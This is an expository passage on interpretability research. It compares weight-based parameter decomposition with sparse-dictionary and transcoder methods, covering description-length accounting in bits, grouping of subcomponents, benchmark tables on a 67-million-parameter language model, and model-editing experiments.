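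The bias may also explain the misplaced weights in the hand-built network that computes four wave-shaped functions, where two components' output weights in one layer ended up in other components. Braun and colleagues suggest one possible cause is that the rank penalty was too strong for weights that stood alone in a layer. This is plausible because all the network's neurons write to the same output, so each layer's output matrix has rank one. Moving one component's output weights into another component that already has output weights in that layer lowers the first component's rank without raising the second's.

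One remedy would be to let each subcomponent span all the matrices, with rank one in each, and count it only once. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested this in 2025, after Braun and colleagues had some success with a similar restriction in a two-layer model. The count would still depend on how the architecture arranges its matrices, and Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that does not refer to layers. They speculate that one could come from the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely a network's weights can vary without increasing its loss.

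### One direction per latent

Dictionary training needs no simplicity loss because the form of the model makes each latent simple. A transcoder latent computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v^\top x + b)\,u,$$

so it reads one direction, applies one threshold and writes one direction. It cannot have one job for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, since the ReLU removes the negative ones. It can still merge two jobs that write the same direction, by reading $v_1 + v_2$. If the jobs never occur together, the number of active latents stays the same, just as it does for components.

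In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that writes to four layers counts as one active latent, whereas in parameter decomposition, a mechanism with weights in four layers needs at least four subcomponents.

The fixed form also restricts transcoders, which need many latents to describe a single rotation of many dimensions, however researchers group those latents. Parameter decomposition can at least recover the rotation by adding rank-one pieces together.

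Cao and colleagues describe another kind of simplicity, in which each weight component affects, or depends on, only a few features. Ideally, they would remove components or features and penalise the total effect over all pairs. With 24,576 of each, as in their decomposition of GPT-2 small, there are about 604 million pairs, far too many to test at every training step. Instead, they give each component the same on-off switch as one latent of a dictionary, which ties the component to a single feature by design.

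### What rank does not measure

A component of an MLP's input matrix can have rank one whether it writes to one neuron or to thousands. In the network that computes pairwise ANDs, each input's column of weights writes to all 1,000 neurons. A column that wrote to only ten would be much easier to follow, but it would score no better on rank or frequency.

A transcoder latent contains its own nonlinearity, so we can read its whole function from its formula. A weight component passes its output to neurons that other components also use, so its effect can depend on what those components contribute. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call a short description of the weights only a proxy for what they want, a short description of the computation. They say they have no principled, general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity and consider finding one an open problem.

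The researchers' preliminary analysis of the language model's MLPs suggests that subcomponents interact at the neurons more simply than they could in the worst case. The researchers speculate that the ablation tests encourage this, because it is hard to remove many components freely if they all interact.

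## Description length as a common measure for features and mechanisms

Looking for fewer active latents and looking for fewer needed components are both ways of looking for a shorter description. Information theory measures a description's length by the number of bits needed to send it. Researchers have applied this measure to both features and mechanisms, and for mechanisms it gives a formula with minimality and simplicity as its two parts.

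### A sender and a receiver

Suppose a sender has to transmit some data to a receiver, and the two can agree on a code beforehand. The sender can use any regularity in the data to shorten the message. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 bits. If a sequence repeats "0001" 2,500 times, the sender can replace it with a one-line program. A sequence of fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A sequence with four times as many 0s as 1s takes about 7,200 bits, because the best code uses $-\log_2 P$ bits for an outcome of probability $P$, which is 0.32 bits for each 0 and 2.32 bits for each 1.

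The minimum description length principle turns this into a rule for choosing between hypotheses. The sender first describes a hypothesis $H$, then describes the data $D$ with its help, and the best hypothesis is the one that minimises the total

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

Suppose the data are points on a graph and the hypotheses are polynomials. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors to send, but it has many coefficients. A straight line has only two coefficients but may leave large errors. The total description length of the coefficients and errors is usually smallest for a polynomial of intermediate degree.

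The total description length also depends on what the receiver already has. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for neural networks in which Alice sends Bob the labels of a dataset whose inputs he already has, so the inputs add nothing to the total. We therefore have to decide what the receiver starts with and what he should be able to reconstruct before we count any bits.

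### Bits for a dictionary

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the minimum description length principle to sparse autoencoders. A receiver must reconstruct a network's activations to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the active latents for each token. With enough tokens, the decoder's share of the total description length becomes negligible.

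For each active latent, the sender has to state which one it is and how strong it is. If the dictionary has $M$ latents and each strength takes $B$ bits, a token costs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M).$$

Lowering L0 at the same error usually takes a larger dictionary, which makes each index longer. Reducing one part of the formula therefore usually increases the other.

For one layer of GPT-2, a published autoencoder has 25,000 latents, about 65 of them active per token. Listing a token's active latents, with 7 bits for the strength of each, takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder because it captures only 93% of the variance.

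At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that exactly one is active at a time. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the index takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 bits of precision for a total of 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits, which is seven times 1,999, so they seem to have multiplied by the precision instead of adding it. With either figure, the sparsest dictionary has a longer description than the ordinary one, even without counting its impossibly large decoder.

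They then trained autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. To make the comparison fair, they kept only autoencoders with the same reconstruction error and rounded the latents as coarsely as that error allowed, to about 5 bits each. They calculated the number of bits from how often each value occurred and chose the autoencoder with the lowest total.

Its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Denser autoencoders had latents for small fragments, and sparser ones had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The sparsest autoencoders had therefore begun to memorise examples instead of splitting them into reusable parts. The method requires training many autoencoders and comparing them afterwards, because the description length is not part of the training loss.

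A short message can still be hard to interpret. A complicated nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the receiver could then understand a latent only together with all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents must be the sum of their separate explanations. Ordinary linear decoders satisfy this condition.

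### When the sparsest dictionary is not the shortest

A simple example of feature splitting shows how sparsity differs from description length. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or it could add a third latent that replaces the other two when both features are present. The third latent always lowers L0, because inputs with both features then activate one latent instead of two.

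To find the number of bits, we add up the cost of saying whether each latent is on. For a latent that is on with probability $p$, the average cost is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Both features present on | Latents in the dictionary | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
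| 5% of inputs | A only, B only, both | 0.15 | 0.859 |

The third latent makes the description longer if the features are independent, and so occur together on 1% of inputs, but it saves bits if they occur together on 5%. Description length thus gives a rule for when splitting is worthwhile, whereas minimising L0 always favours it.

Features that form a hierarchy can also reverse the ranking. Suppose 20% of inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds. With separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", L0 is 0.20 and the description length is 0.938 bits. The sender could instead state whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird. L0 rises to 0.30 because a bird now activates two latents, but the description length falls to 0.922 bits. The difference is small here, but Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the hierarchical code is always shorter.

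### One label for several directions

A sender can also save bits by giving a group of directions a single label. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper with Bushnaq and Sharkey among its authors, trained dictionaries whose latents come in blocks of $b$ directions that are active together. With $k$ of $G$ blocks active, the labels cost

$$\log_2 \binom{G}{k}$$

bits, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $k$ blocks. For example, stating which 64 of 16,384 separate latents are active takes about 600 bits. If the same latents form 4,096 blocks of four and 16 blocks are active, the labels take about 148 bits.

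Besides the labels, the sender has to transmit the position within each active block, any remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. Larger blocks leave less error, but specifying a position within them takes more numbers.

Fel and colleagues compared these totals for DINOv3, a vision model, at a fixed level of error, which they set by degrading the activations until performance on other tasks began to drop. This happened at a loss of about 20% of the variance for image classification, but only about 10% for depth estimation. At the 20% level, the description was shortest with blocks of two to four directions, and single directions always took more bits. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three.

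### Bits for mechanisms

Braun and colleagues apply the same reasoning to parameter components. The sender must now convey which of $C$ components the network used on an input and how much each one mattered. Suppose first that every component has rank one and that stating its attribution takes $\alpha$ bits.

The sender could transmit all $C$ attributions in a fixed order, which takes $C\alpha$ bits and no indices. If most attributions are zero, it takes fewer bits to send only the nonzero ones, each with an index of $\log_2 C$ bits. With $C = 1{,}024$ and $\alpha = 8$, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of five active components takes $5 \times (10 + 8) = 90$ bits. The sparse code remains shorter until 456 components, almost half the total, are active.

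Suppose two of these components are always active together. Sending them separately takes $2 \times (10 + 8) = 36$ bits. If we merge them into one component of rank two, a single index identifies both, and the total falls to $10 + 2 \times 8 = 26$ bits. The saving comes from sending fewer indices, as it does with blocks of latents.

Summing over all active components gives the description length of a single input:

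$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \log_2 C \cdot (\text{active components}) + \alpha \cdot (\text{total rank of the active components}).$$

The first term is minimality and the second is simplicity. Braun and colleagues add a separate loss for faithfulness, which does not follow from this calculation.

The formula can also guide how we weight the two terms. In our example, a unit of rank adds 0.8 times as much to the description length as a component does. In the toy model with five features, splitting the matrix into its columns gives a lower total than keeping it whole once this ratio exceeds about 0.12, so a ratio of 0.8 would clearly favor the columns. In practice, Braun and colleagues tune both coefficients instead of calculating them from $C$ and a precision.

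### When merging saves bits

Most pairs of components are active together only some of the time. If we merge such a pair, the sender has to describe both components even when only one is active, and describing the inactive one takes extra bits.

Suppose two rank-one components are each active on $s$ inputs, and when one is active, the other is active with probability $q$. Sent separately, they cost $2s(\log_2 C + \alpha)$ bits. At least one of them is active on $(2-q)s$ inputs, so the merged component costs $(2-q)s(\log_2 C + 2\alpha)$ bits. If $C$ is large enough that losing one component hardly changes $\log_2 C$, merging gives a shorter description when

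$$q > \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + \log_2 C}.$$

With $\alpha = 8$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the threshold is $16/26$, or about 0.62. If each component is active on 100 inputs, describing them separately takes 3,600 bits. Describing them as one merged component takes 3,900 bits at $q = 0.5$ but 3,120 at $q = 0.8$.

Merging two components is less likely to shorten the description when one is active more often than the other. Suppose one is active on 100 inputs and the other on only 10 of those. Merging them lengthens the description from 1,980 bits to 2,600, because it then includes the rarer component on 90 inputs that don't use it. With these settings, merging shortens the description only if the rarer component is active at least 44% as often as the common one.

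### What the receiver does with the attributions

The factor of two in front of $\alpha$ needs a justification. In 2025, a commenter on the forum post that announced the attribution-based method pointed out that a component has only one attribution, whatever its rank. By that reasoning, a merged pair should take 18 bits rather than 26.

An author replied that the idea was to encode the attribution of each rank-one piece separately. The method does in effect calculate these attributions, because a component's attribution combines those of its pieces. But the author conceded that this part of the argument was unsatisfying. The receiver does not need separate attributions to know which components to switch on, so the sender might as well add them up first.

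The author suggested that the receiver might be studying the causal steps of a forward pass and have left the heavy computation to the sender. The receiver would then want the shortest summary that she could unpack with little computation. The author was unsure whether this explanation was right. The commenter thought the point mattered little in practice, because description length would still justify minimality and researchers could add a penalty on rank for its own sake.

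If a merged component takes $\log_2 C + \alpha$ bits regardless of its rank, the threshold for $q$ in the derivation falls to zero and any overlap makes merging worthwhile. The shortest description is then a single component equal to the whole network, which needs no index and takes 8 bits. Only the rank term prevents this, so the case for simplicity depends on the receiver having some use for it.

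### Two receivers

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the rank term a different justification. They use description length to group their rank-one subcomponents into components. For $k$ groups, the cost over a dataset is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of token positions that need group $i$ and $r_i$ is the group's total rank. A group counts as needed if any of its members is.

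The two terms correspond to two receivers. One needs explanations for a whole dataset, so the sender transmits all the components once and afterwards sends only indices. The other needs to understand a single input and has no dictionary of components, so the message has to contain the weights of the components needed for that input, and its length grows with their rank.

This answers the commenter's objection, because someone who wants to inspect a mechanism needs its weights. But $\alpha$ is no longer the number of bits needed to describe anything in particular. A rank-one piece of an MLP matrix in the 67-million-parameter model has 3,840 numbers, which would take 30,720 bits at 8 bits each. With $\alpha$ that large and 1,024 components, the merging threshold would be 0.9998, so almost only inseparable pairs would merge. Bushnaq and colleagues instead treat $\alpha$ as a choice about how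 much to value short explanations of single inputs compared with a consistent account of the whole dataset.

### Why frequent components need more precision

The receiver's lack of a dictionary also helps explain the frequency penalty, which counts each use of a component more heavily the more often the network uses it. Bushnaq and colleagues start from the fact that the sender has to round the weights.

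If the sender uses $b$ bits per number, the rounding error $\delta$ is proportional to $2^{-b}$. Suppose this error does no harm on inputs that do not need the component, and raises the KL divergence by about $a\,\delta^n$ on each input that does, for some constants $a$ and $n$. If $s$ inputs need the component, the total damage is $s\,a\,\delta^n$. Keeping it below a fixed limit requires

$$b > \frac{1}{n}\log_2 s + \text{constant}.$$

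If the components reproduce the original output exactly before rounding, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so small rounding errors raise it quadratically and $n = 2$. A component needed on 1,000 inputs then takes about 3.3 more bits per number than one needed on only 10.

The sender has to transmit these more precise weights on each of the $s$ inputs, so the total contains a term that grows like $s\log_2 s$, which is the form of the frequency penalty. If the receiver had a dictionary, the sender would transmit the weights only once, and the extra precision would add a term like $\log_2 s$ instead. The argument therefore works only if the sender repeats the weights for every input. It also assumes that errors in any component do about equal damage, which is unlikely to hold exactly.

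### Grouping subcomponents

To find groups with a short total description length, Bushnaq and colleagues start with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merge two groups. Always choosing the merge that saves the most bits could leave them stuck with a poor grouping, so they choose at random, mostly from the five or so best options. They continue until only one group is left, then go back to the point where further merging stopped saving bits.

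The procedure considers only subcomponents that the network needs at the same token position. This is a problem for attention, where a query and a key can belong to the same mechanism without ever being needed at the same position.

Grouping after training can also make the ablation tests too strict. Two subcomponents that cancel each other both count as needed if we can ablate them independently. If they formed one component with one mask, we could remove them together. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could form the groups during training. They did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

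Being needed together may not be the best sign that two subcomponents belong together. In a 2026 experiment, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared this sign with gradient-based measures. The main alternative treats two subcomponents as similar if small changes to them would move the network's output in similar ways. Mayner had predicted that this measure would work better.

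The first test used 20 published decompositions of small networks, in which the correct groups can be read from the weights. The score is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one:

| Measure of similarity | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal importances, as continuous values | 0.992 |
| Causal importances, rounded to 0 or 1 at a cutoff of 0.1 | 0.976 |
| Causal importances, rounded to 0 or 1 at a cutoff of 0.01 | 0.761 |
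| Best gradient-based measure | 0.248 |
| Gradient measure that Mayner expected to win | −0.012 |

The prediction was clearly wrong for these networks. Bushnaq and colleagues round importances at 0.01 by default, which was the weakest of the three co-activation measures here, so the result also suggests that replacing that default would be an easy improvement. However, these networks suit co-activation unusually well. Their inputs are active independently, so subcomponents that serve the same input are needed together, while those that serve different inputs seldom are. Mayner also gave every measure the correct number of groups, so these scores do not test whether description length would find that number.

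The results were reversed on 27 other decompositions with planted groups, where the method expected to win scored 0.36 and co-activation did no better than chance. The causal importances in this benchmark carried almost no information about the groups, and Mayner regards the result as specific to how the benchmark was built. Still, it shows that co-activation depends on a predictor that has learned meaningful importances.

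Mayner then divided the subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter language model into 1,024 groups. When the same total rank was kept, the model's predictions changed less if the groups were based on co-activation. Mayner also compared the groupings on the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", measuring how much the log-probability of "her" changed between having all groups off and all groups on. Switching on only the co-activation groups selected for this behaviour produced 99.9% of that change, while the groups from two gradient-based measures produced almost none.

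The co-activation groups were less specific, though. On prompts about closing brackets and similar marks, removing them disrupted unrelated text far more than removing the gradient-based groups did, with a KL divergence about 6 higher in one comparison. Some of their advantage may therefore come from containing parts the model needs for almost any text.

### Why the bits are not interchangeable

Both families now have a length in bits, but the two lengths are not directly comparable because they measure descriptions of different things. The GPT-2 autoencoder takes 1,405 bits per token to describe the activations at one place in the model. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed needs 205 of its 9,972 subcomponents on an average token, and describing which weights it uses across 24 matrices would take about 4,360 bits with $\alpha = 8$. The first message lets its receiver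 rebuild a vector of activations, while the second lets a receiver who also has the input and the components run an approximation of the network.

Even for the same decomposition, the length depends on the code. The earlier example of two jobs, each on 250 of 1,000 positions, shows this for one merged component and two separate ones:

| Way of measuring | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|
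| Fixed-length index and attribution, $C = 1{,}024$ and $\alpha = 8$ | 9,000 bits | 9,000 bits |
| Whether each component is on, coded by frequency | 1,000 bits | 1,623 bits |
| Frequency penalty | 4,484 | 3,986 |

The single component and the split have the same description length under the fixed-length code. The code in the second row, which Ayonrinde and colleagues use for on-off latents, is shorter for the single component because it doesn't have to specify which job is being done. Only the frequency penalty favours the split, which an interpretability researcher would want.

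This problem remains despite two results that limit how much description length can depend on the choice of code. According to Grünwald, the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for two-part codes that are general enough to exploit any computable regularity. The codes for latents and components are far too restricted for either result to apply. Both results also concern different codes for the same data, whereas these codes describe different things. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, so the choice between hypotheses is arbitrary unless there is a principled reason for the code.

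Learning theory offers one link between weights and activations. Yang and colleagues split an upper bound on how much a layer's activations reveal about the training inputs into two terms, one for a fixed network and one for how much the trained network depends on the data. The length of a code for the weights limits the second term. This limit concerns all the weights that produce the layer's activations, so it does not provide a way to convert between the latents and components in use on one input.

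Neither code describes the computation itself, the sequence of nonlinear steps from input to output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore regard a short list of the weights in use as only a proxy for a short description of that computation.

The ping pong network with 64 circuits shows how this proxy can mislead. Each input needs one piece, whether we split the network's matrix into eight columns or 64 single entries. Indexing a column takes 3 bits and indexing an entry takes 6, so the mechanism code is shorter for the columns, even though each column contains eight different circuits. The 3 bits saved would have identified which of those eight circuits ran. A receiver of the shorter message would have to work that out from the biases that suppress the other seven.

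## How the two approaches compare on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the main direct comparison of the two approaches on their four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model, comparing its subcomponents with transcoders they trained on its MLPs. The subcomponents performed better at first, but this advantage disappeared when the transcoders had the same training objective.

### What the decomposition contains

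The method started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were still in use, meaning that each had an average causal importance above one in a million. An average token needs 205 of these, or 2.1%.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per token | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |

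The share of subcomponents a token needs is similar across the last three layers, although the number in use varies by a factor of four. These percentages exclude unused slots. If we divided by all 38,912 slots, the average token would need only 0.5%, but that number would mostly reflect how many slots the researchers provided.

### How well the needed parts reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss on new text under several masking rules, always leaving out the remainder. They also reported pretraining compute recovered, the share of the original training run that the model needed to reach the same loss.

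| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent, scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

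With only the needed subcomponents, the model has a loss of 2.94 and gives the correct next token about 21% less probability than the original does, on a geometric average. The damage looks larger when compared with training progress, because the increase in loss is as large as the improvement over the last seven eighths of the original model's training, about 0.23.

The measure is especially harsh on this model, which was trained on about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 for each parameter. Its loss probably changed very slowly for most of the run, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large share of the compute. This also makes comparisons between models unreliable. OpenAI researchers had earlier reported 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their own 8% to 27% favourable by comparison, since they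 replaced the attention and MLP matrices of every layer. But they caution that the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training compute.

Random masks give a better result than keeping only the needed subcomponents. They leave the supposedly unneeded subcomponents about half on, and these evidently still contribute. The decomposition also fails against a strong adversary, as the earlier robustness tests showed.

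### The first comparison with transcoders

A transcoder replaces an MLP, so the comparison covers only the model's MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders, each of which predicts the output of one MLP, and cross-layer transcoders. Their dictionaries had about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with 8 to 64 active per layer. The researchers then replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose.

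A latent and a subcomponent are different objects, so the result could depend on how they are counted. The simplest count is the number of active latents per layer or needed subcomponents per matrix. This favours subcomponents, because an MLP has two matrices, and cross-layer latents, because each can write to several layers. The researchers therefore also counted everything that helps to rebuild one MLP's output, as well as the parameters in the active parts. A per-layer latent has 1,536 parameters and an MLP subcomponent has 3,840. A cross-layer latent in the first layer also has 3,840, since it reads one direction and writes four.

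The subcomponents raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same level of sparsity under all three counting rules, so the choice of rule does not explain their advantage.

The training objective is a more likely explanation. The transcoders were trained to reproduce the activations at each layer, while the subcomponents were trained to preserve the model's final output, which is much closer to what the test measures. Activations contain plenty of detail that later layers don't use, and a transcoder with only a few active latents has to devote some of them to that detail.

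The subcomponents had other advantages too. They were trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders. A large separate network selected which subcomponents to keep, using information from every layer and the whole text, while a transcoder selects its latents with a single matrix that uses one token at one place in the model. Some of the subcomponents' lead could therefore come from better selection, even if the parts themselves were no better.

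### The same objective for both

In a second comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders end to end, so that they also learned to preserve the final output. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. Researchers can also replace just one MLP at a time. A perfect copy of each MLP would do equally well in all three settings.

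The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for subcomponents. A dash marks a combination without a reported figure.

| Trained with | Tested with earlier errors | Tested with original activations | Tested one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | — |
| Transcoders, original activations | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | — |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.56–0.99 | — | 0.13–0.19 |
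| Subcomponents | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders now match or beat the subcomponents when tested under conditions similar to their training. With original activations as input and 16 active latents per layer, a per-layer transcoder raises the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the subcomponents. The subcomponents' lead in the first comparison therefore came largely from end-to-end training and is not evidence that the mechanisms a model needs are sparser than its active features.

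The increases in loss for the subcomponents are also higher than we would expect. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, across all 24 matrices, raised the loss by 0.23, but here the same rule raises it by at least 0.32 in the MLPs alone. The two evaluations probably differ in more than the number of matrices.

The subcomponents do have an advantage in stability. A transcoder trained with earlier errors learns to correct them, and these corrections do harm when the errors are absent. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues say subcomponents avoid it because masked subcomponents are still part of the original MLP, with the same nonlinearity, and because training masks random selections of matrices, so the subcomponents are trained under conditions similar to all three tests.

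The second reason would also apply to transcoders. Researchers could replace a random selection of MLPs with transcoders at each training step, which would stop a transcoder from relying on one particular pattern of errors. Until someone tests transcoders trained this way, we cannot tell how much of the stability comes from decomposing the weights and how much from more varied training.

### Are the parts interpretable?

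Bushnaq and colleagues tested interpretability with intruder detection. A language model sees several texts in which a part is active and one in which it is not, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The test is easier if the part responds to one recognisable kind of text.

Subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on activations, and better than transcoders trained end to end, but only when causal importances below 0.1 were ignored. Without this cutoff, the subcomponents scored much worse. The cutoff is defensible because removing the weak uses below it raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. However, the count of 205 includes many of these weak uses, which are hard to interpret and hardly affect the output.

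End-to-end training also makes the parts less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated each method with different random starting values and matched every part to its most similar counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarities were as follows:

| Parts compared | Trained on activations | Trained end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder latents | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents | 0.61 | 0.35 |
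| Directions that subcomponents read | — | 0.52 |
| Directions that subcomponents write | — | 0.48 |

Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13. Trained subcomponents are slightly more consistent than transcoder latents trained with the same kind of objective. Both are far less consistent than latents trained on activations. The objective has a larger effect here than the choice between features and mechanisms.

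It is unclear how much this inconsistency matters. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case different runs could find different ones. But a researcher who names a particular subcomponent as one of the network's mechanisms would want to find it again in a second run. Targeted decompositions may be easier to reproduce. Vigouroux and Sharkey found strong agreement between two runs on a pair of short Python prompts, especially in the directions that the subcomponents read.

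### A larger dictionary splits, a larger decomposition mostly does not

The approaches differ most clearly when researchers provide more parts than the method needs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponent slots. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once in a million tokens, and sparsity and accuracy were about the same. In the transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

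To check whether the extra latents in a larger dictionary represented new features, the researchers looked for latents in the smaller dictionary that had more than one match in the larger one. Two latents or subcomponents matched if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of latents in the 4,000-latent dictionary had more than one match in the 32,000-latent dictionary. With the same eightfold increase in slots, 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match.

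The second figure looks better than it should. Subcomponents from different runs have an average best similarity of only about 0.48 in their output directions, so many of them probably have no match above 0.5, let alone two. A method could therefore score well on this test just by being inconsistent between runs. The constant number of subcomponents in use is stronger evidence because it does not have this weakness.

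This difference probably comes from the criterion, because the ablation tests penalise splitting and end-to-end training alone would not. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw no splitting in toy models or in a smaller language model trained on simple stories, but all these results come from the team that developed the method.

### Attention spread over several heads

Transcoders don't decompose attention layers, but parameter decomposition treats attention matrices like any other weight matrices. A subcomponent of a query or key matrix can span all the heads in a layer, and in the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, none is confined to a single head. This alone is weak evidence that heads share computation, because the method does not favor subcomponents that stay within one head.

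The ablations of recent-token attention described earlier give better evidence, since removing one query subcomponent affected several heads at once. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the parts of the activations that these heads read and found little more overlap than between random matrices, and sometimes less. The heads thus seem to share a rule for where to attend but collect different information from there. Other mechanisms involve fewer heads. The one that connects linking verbs to "it" and "there" works mainly in one head, with a smaller contribution from a second.

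Subcomponents can also be followed across layers. For the text "< u , v >", the model has to keep track of which kind of bracket is open. The second layer brings information about the opening bracket forward, which helps trigger a more specific search for an opening bracket in the third. When the researchers removed the third layer's attention output subcomponents at "v", the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.02 while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but had lost the information about which kind.

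Attention can be decomposed without the ablation criterion, because that ability comes from working with weights. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small without it, using 6,144 components per matrix. They studied the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the heads that earlier research had identified as involved, they found components that respond to repeated names. Removing a query and key component from one head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern.

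### Editing the model

If a subcomponent is a real mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They chose a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of an emoticon, and edited it to write the direction that raises the probability of "o". The edit took no training, and the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

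The researchers compared this edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable matrix to the weights. They trained LoRA on either 10 or 947 examples to predict "o" in the same places and leave other predictions alone. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the edit, with fewer side effects on nearby tokens and unrelated text. With 10 examples, it did better on nearby tokens but worse on unrelated text.

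The edit is therefore a proof of concept that does not yet match ordinary fine-tuning, and Goodfire acknowledges the gap in its summary. The case the researchers picked was also easy, because the model has several subcomponents that seem to deal only with emoticons. The LoRA baseline also depended on the decomposition, because its training examples were texts in which the chosen subcomponent was needed.

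A follow-up experiment in 2026 used the same decomposition to fine-tune the model, aiming to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training adjusted a single number, the strength of one subcomponent whose automatically written label mentioned only German, and added no new weights. Training on four German tokens was enough to reduce German to chance level with little damage to English, while LoRA needed 32 tokens.

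That comparison leaves out most of the German data involved, since the decomposition had already processed a great deal of German and the researcher used German examples to find the right subcomponent. The effects on other languages are more informative. The training objective protected only English, and LoRA badly damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well. Adjusting the single subcomponent barely affected French and Spanish but did damage Italian. On closer inspection, the subcomponent also responded to Italian, which explained the damage but meant that its label was wrong. An earlier attempt with 16 subcomponents had harmed several languages, which their labels explained, since most mentioned foreign languages in general.

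The experiment had no sparse autoencoder as a baseline, so it does not show whether a feature for German would have worked as well. The equivalent edit is not obvious, because a feature direction does not determine which weights to change.

Christensen and Riggs had tried a similar edit on GPT-2 small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They decomposed the model on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. In the first MLP, they found two subcomponents specific to Bryant's name and one specific to "Woods". Suppressing the corresponding directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on the other examples tested. For Bryant, they had to suppress two directions, one for his first name and one for his last, probably because "Kobe" alone already suggests basketball.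 For Woods, the edit removed the association only from the name to the sport, since the model could still name him when the prompt asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

### Larger models and an outside test

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey still described the 67-million-parameter model as the largest with a full decomposition. When they kept only the subcomponents that their targeted method found for CSS, the reduced model's predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original's (a KL divergence of about 0.6). On every other language the divergence was at least 2, and for English text the reduced model tended to repeat "the".

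They also decomposed a 12-layer model, with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, for the two Python import phrases. This gave 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to one phrase stopped the model from completing it, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. These are good results for short memorised phrases, but they cover a small part of the model's behaviour. Sharkey also helped to develop the earlier methods.

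Cao and colleagues ran a more independent test, with much less favourable results. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and ran their own version of intruder detection, where chance is again 0.20.

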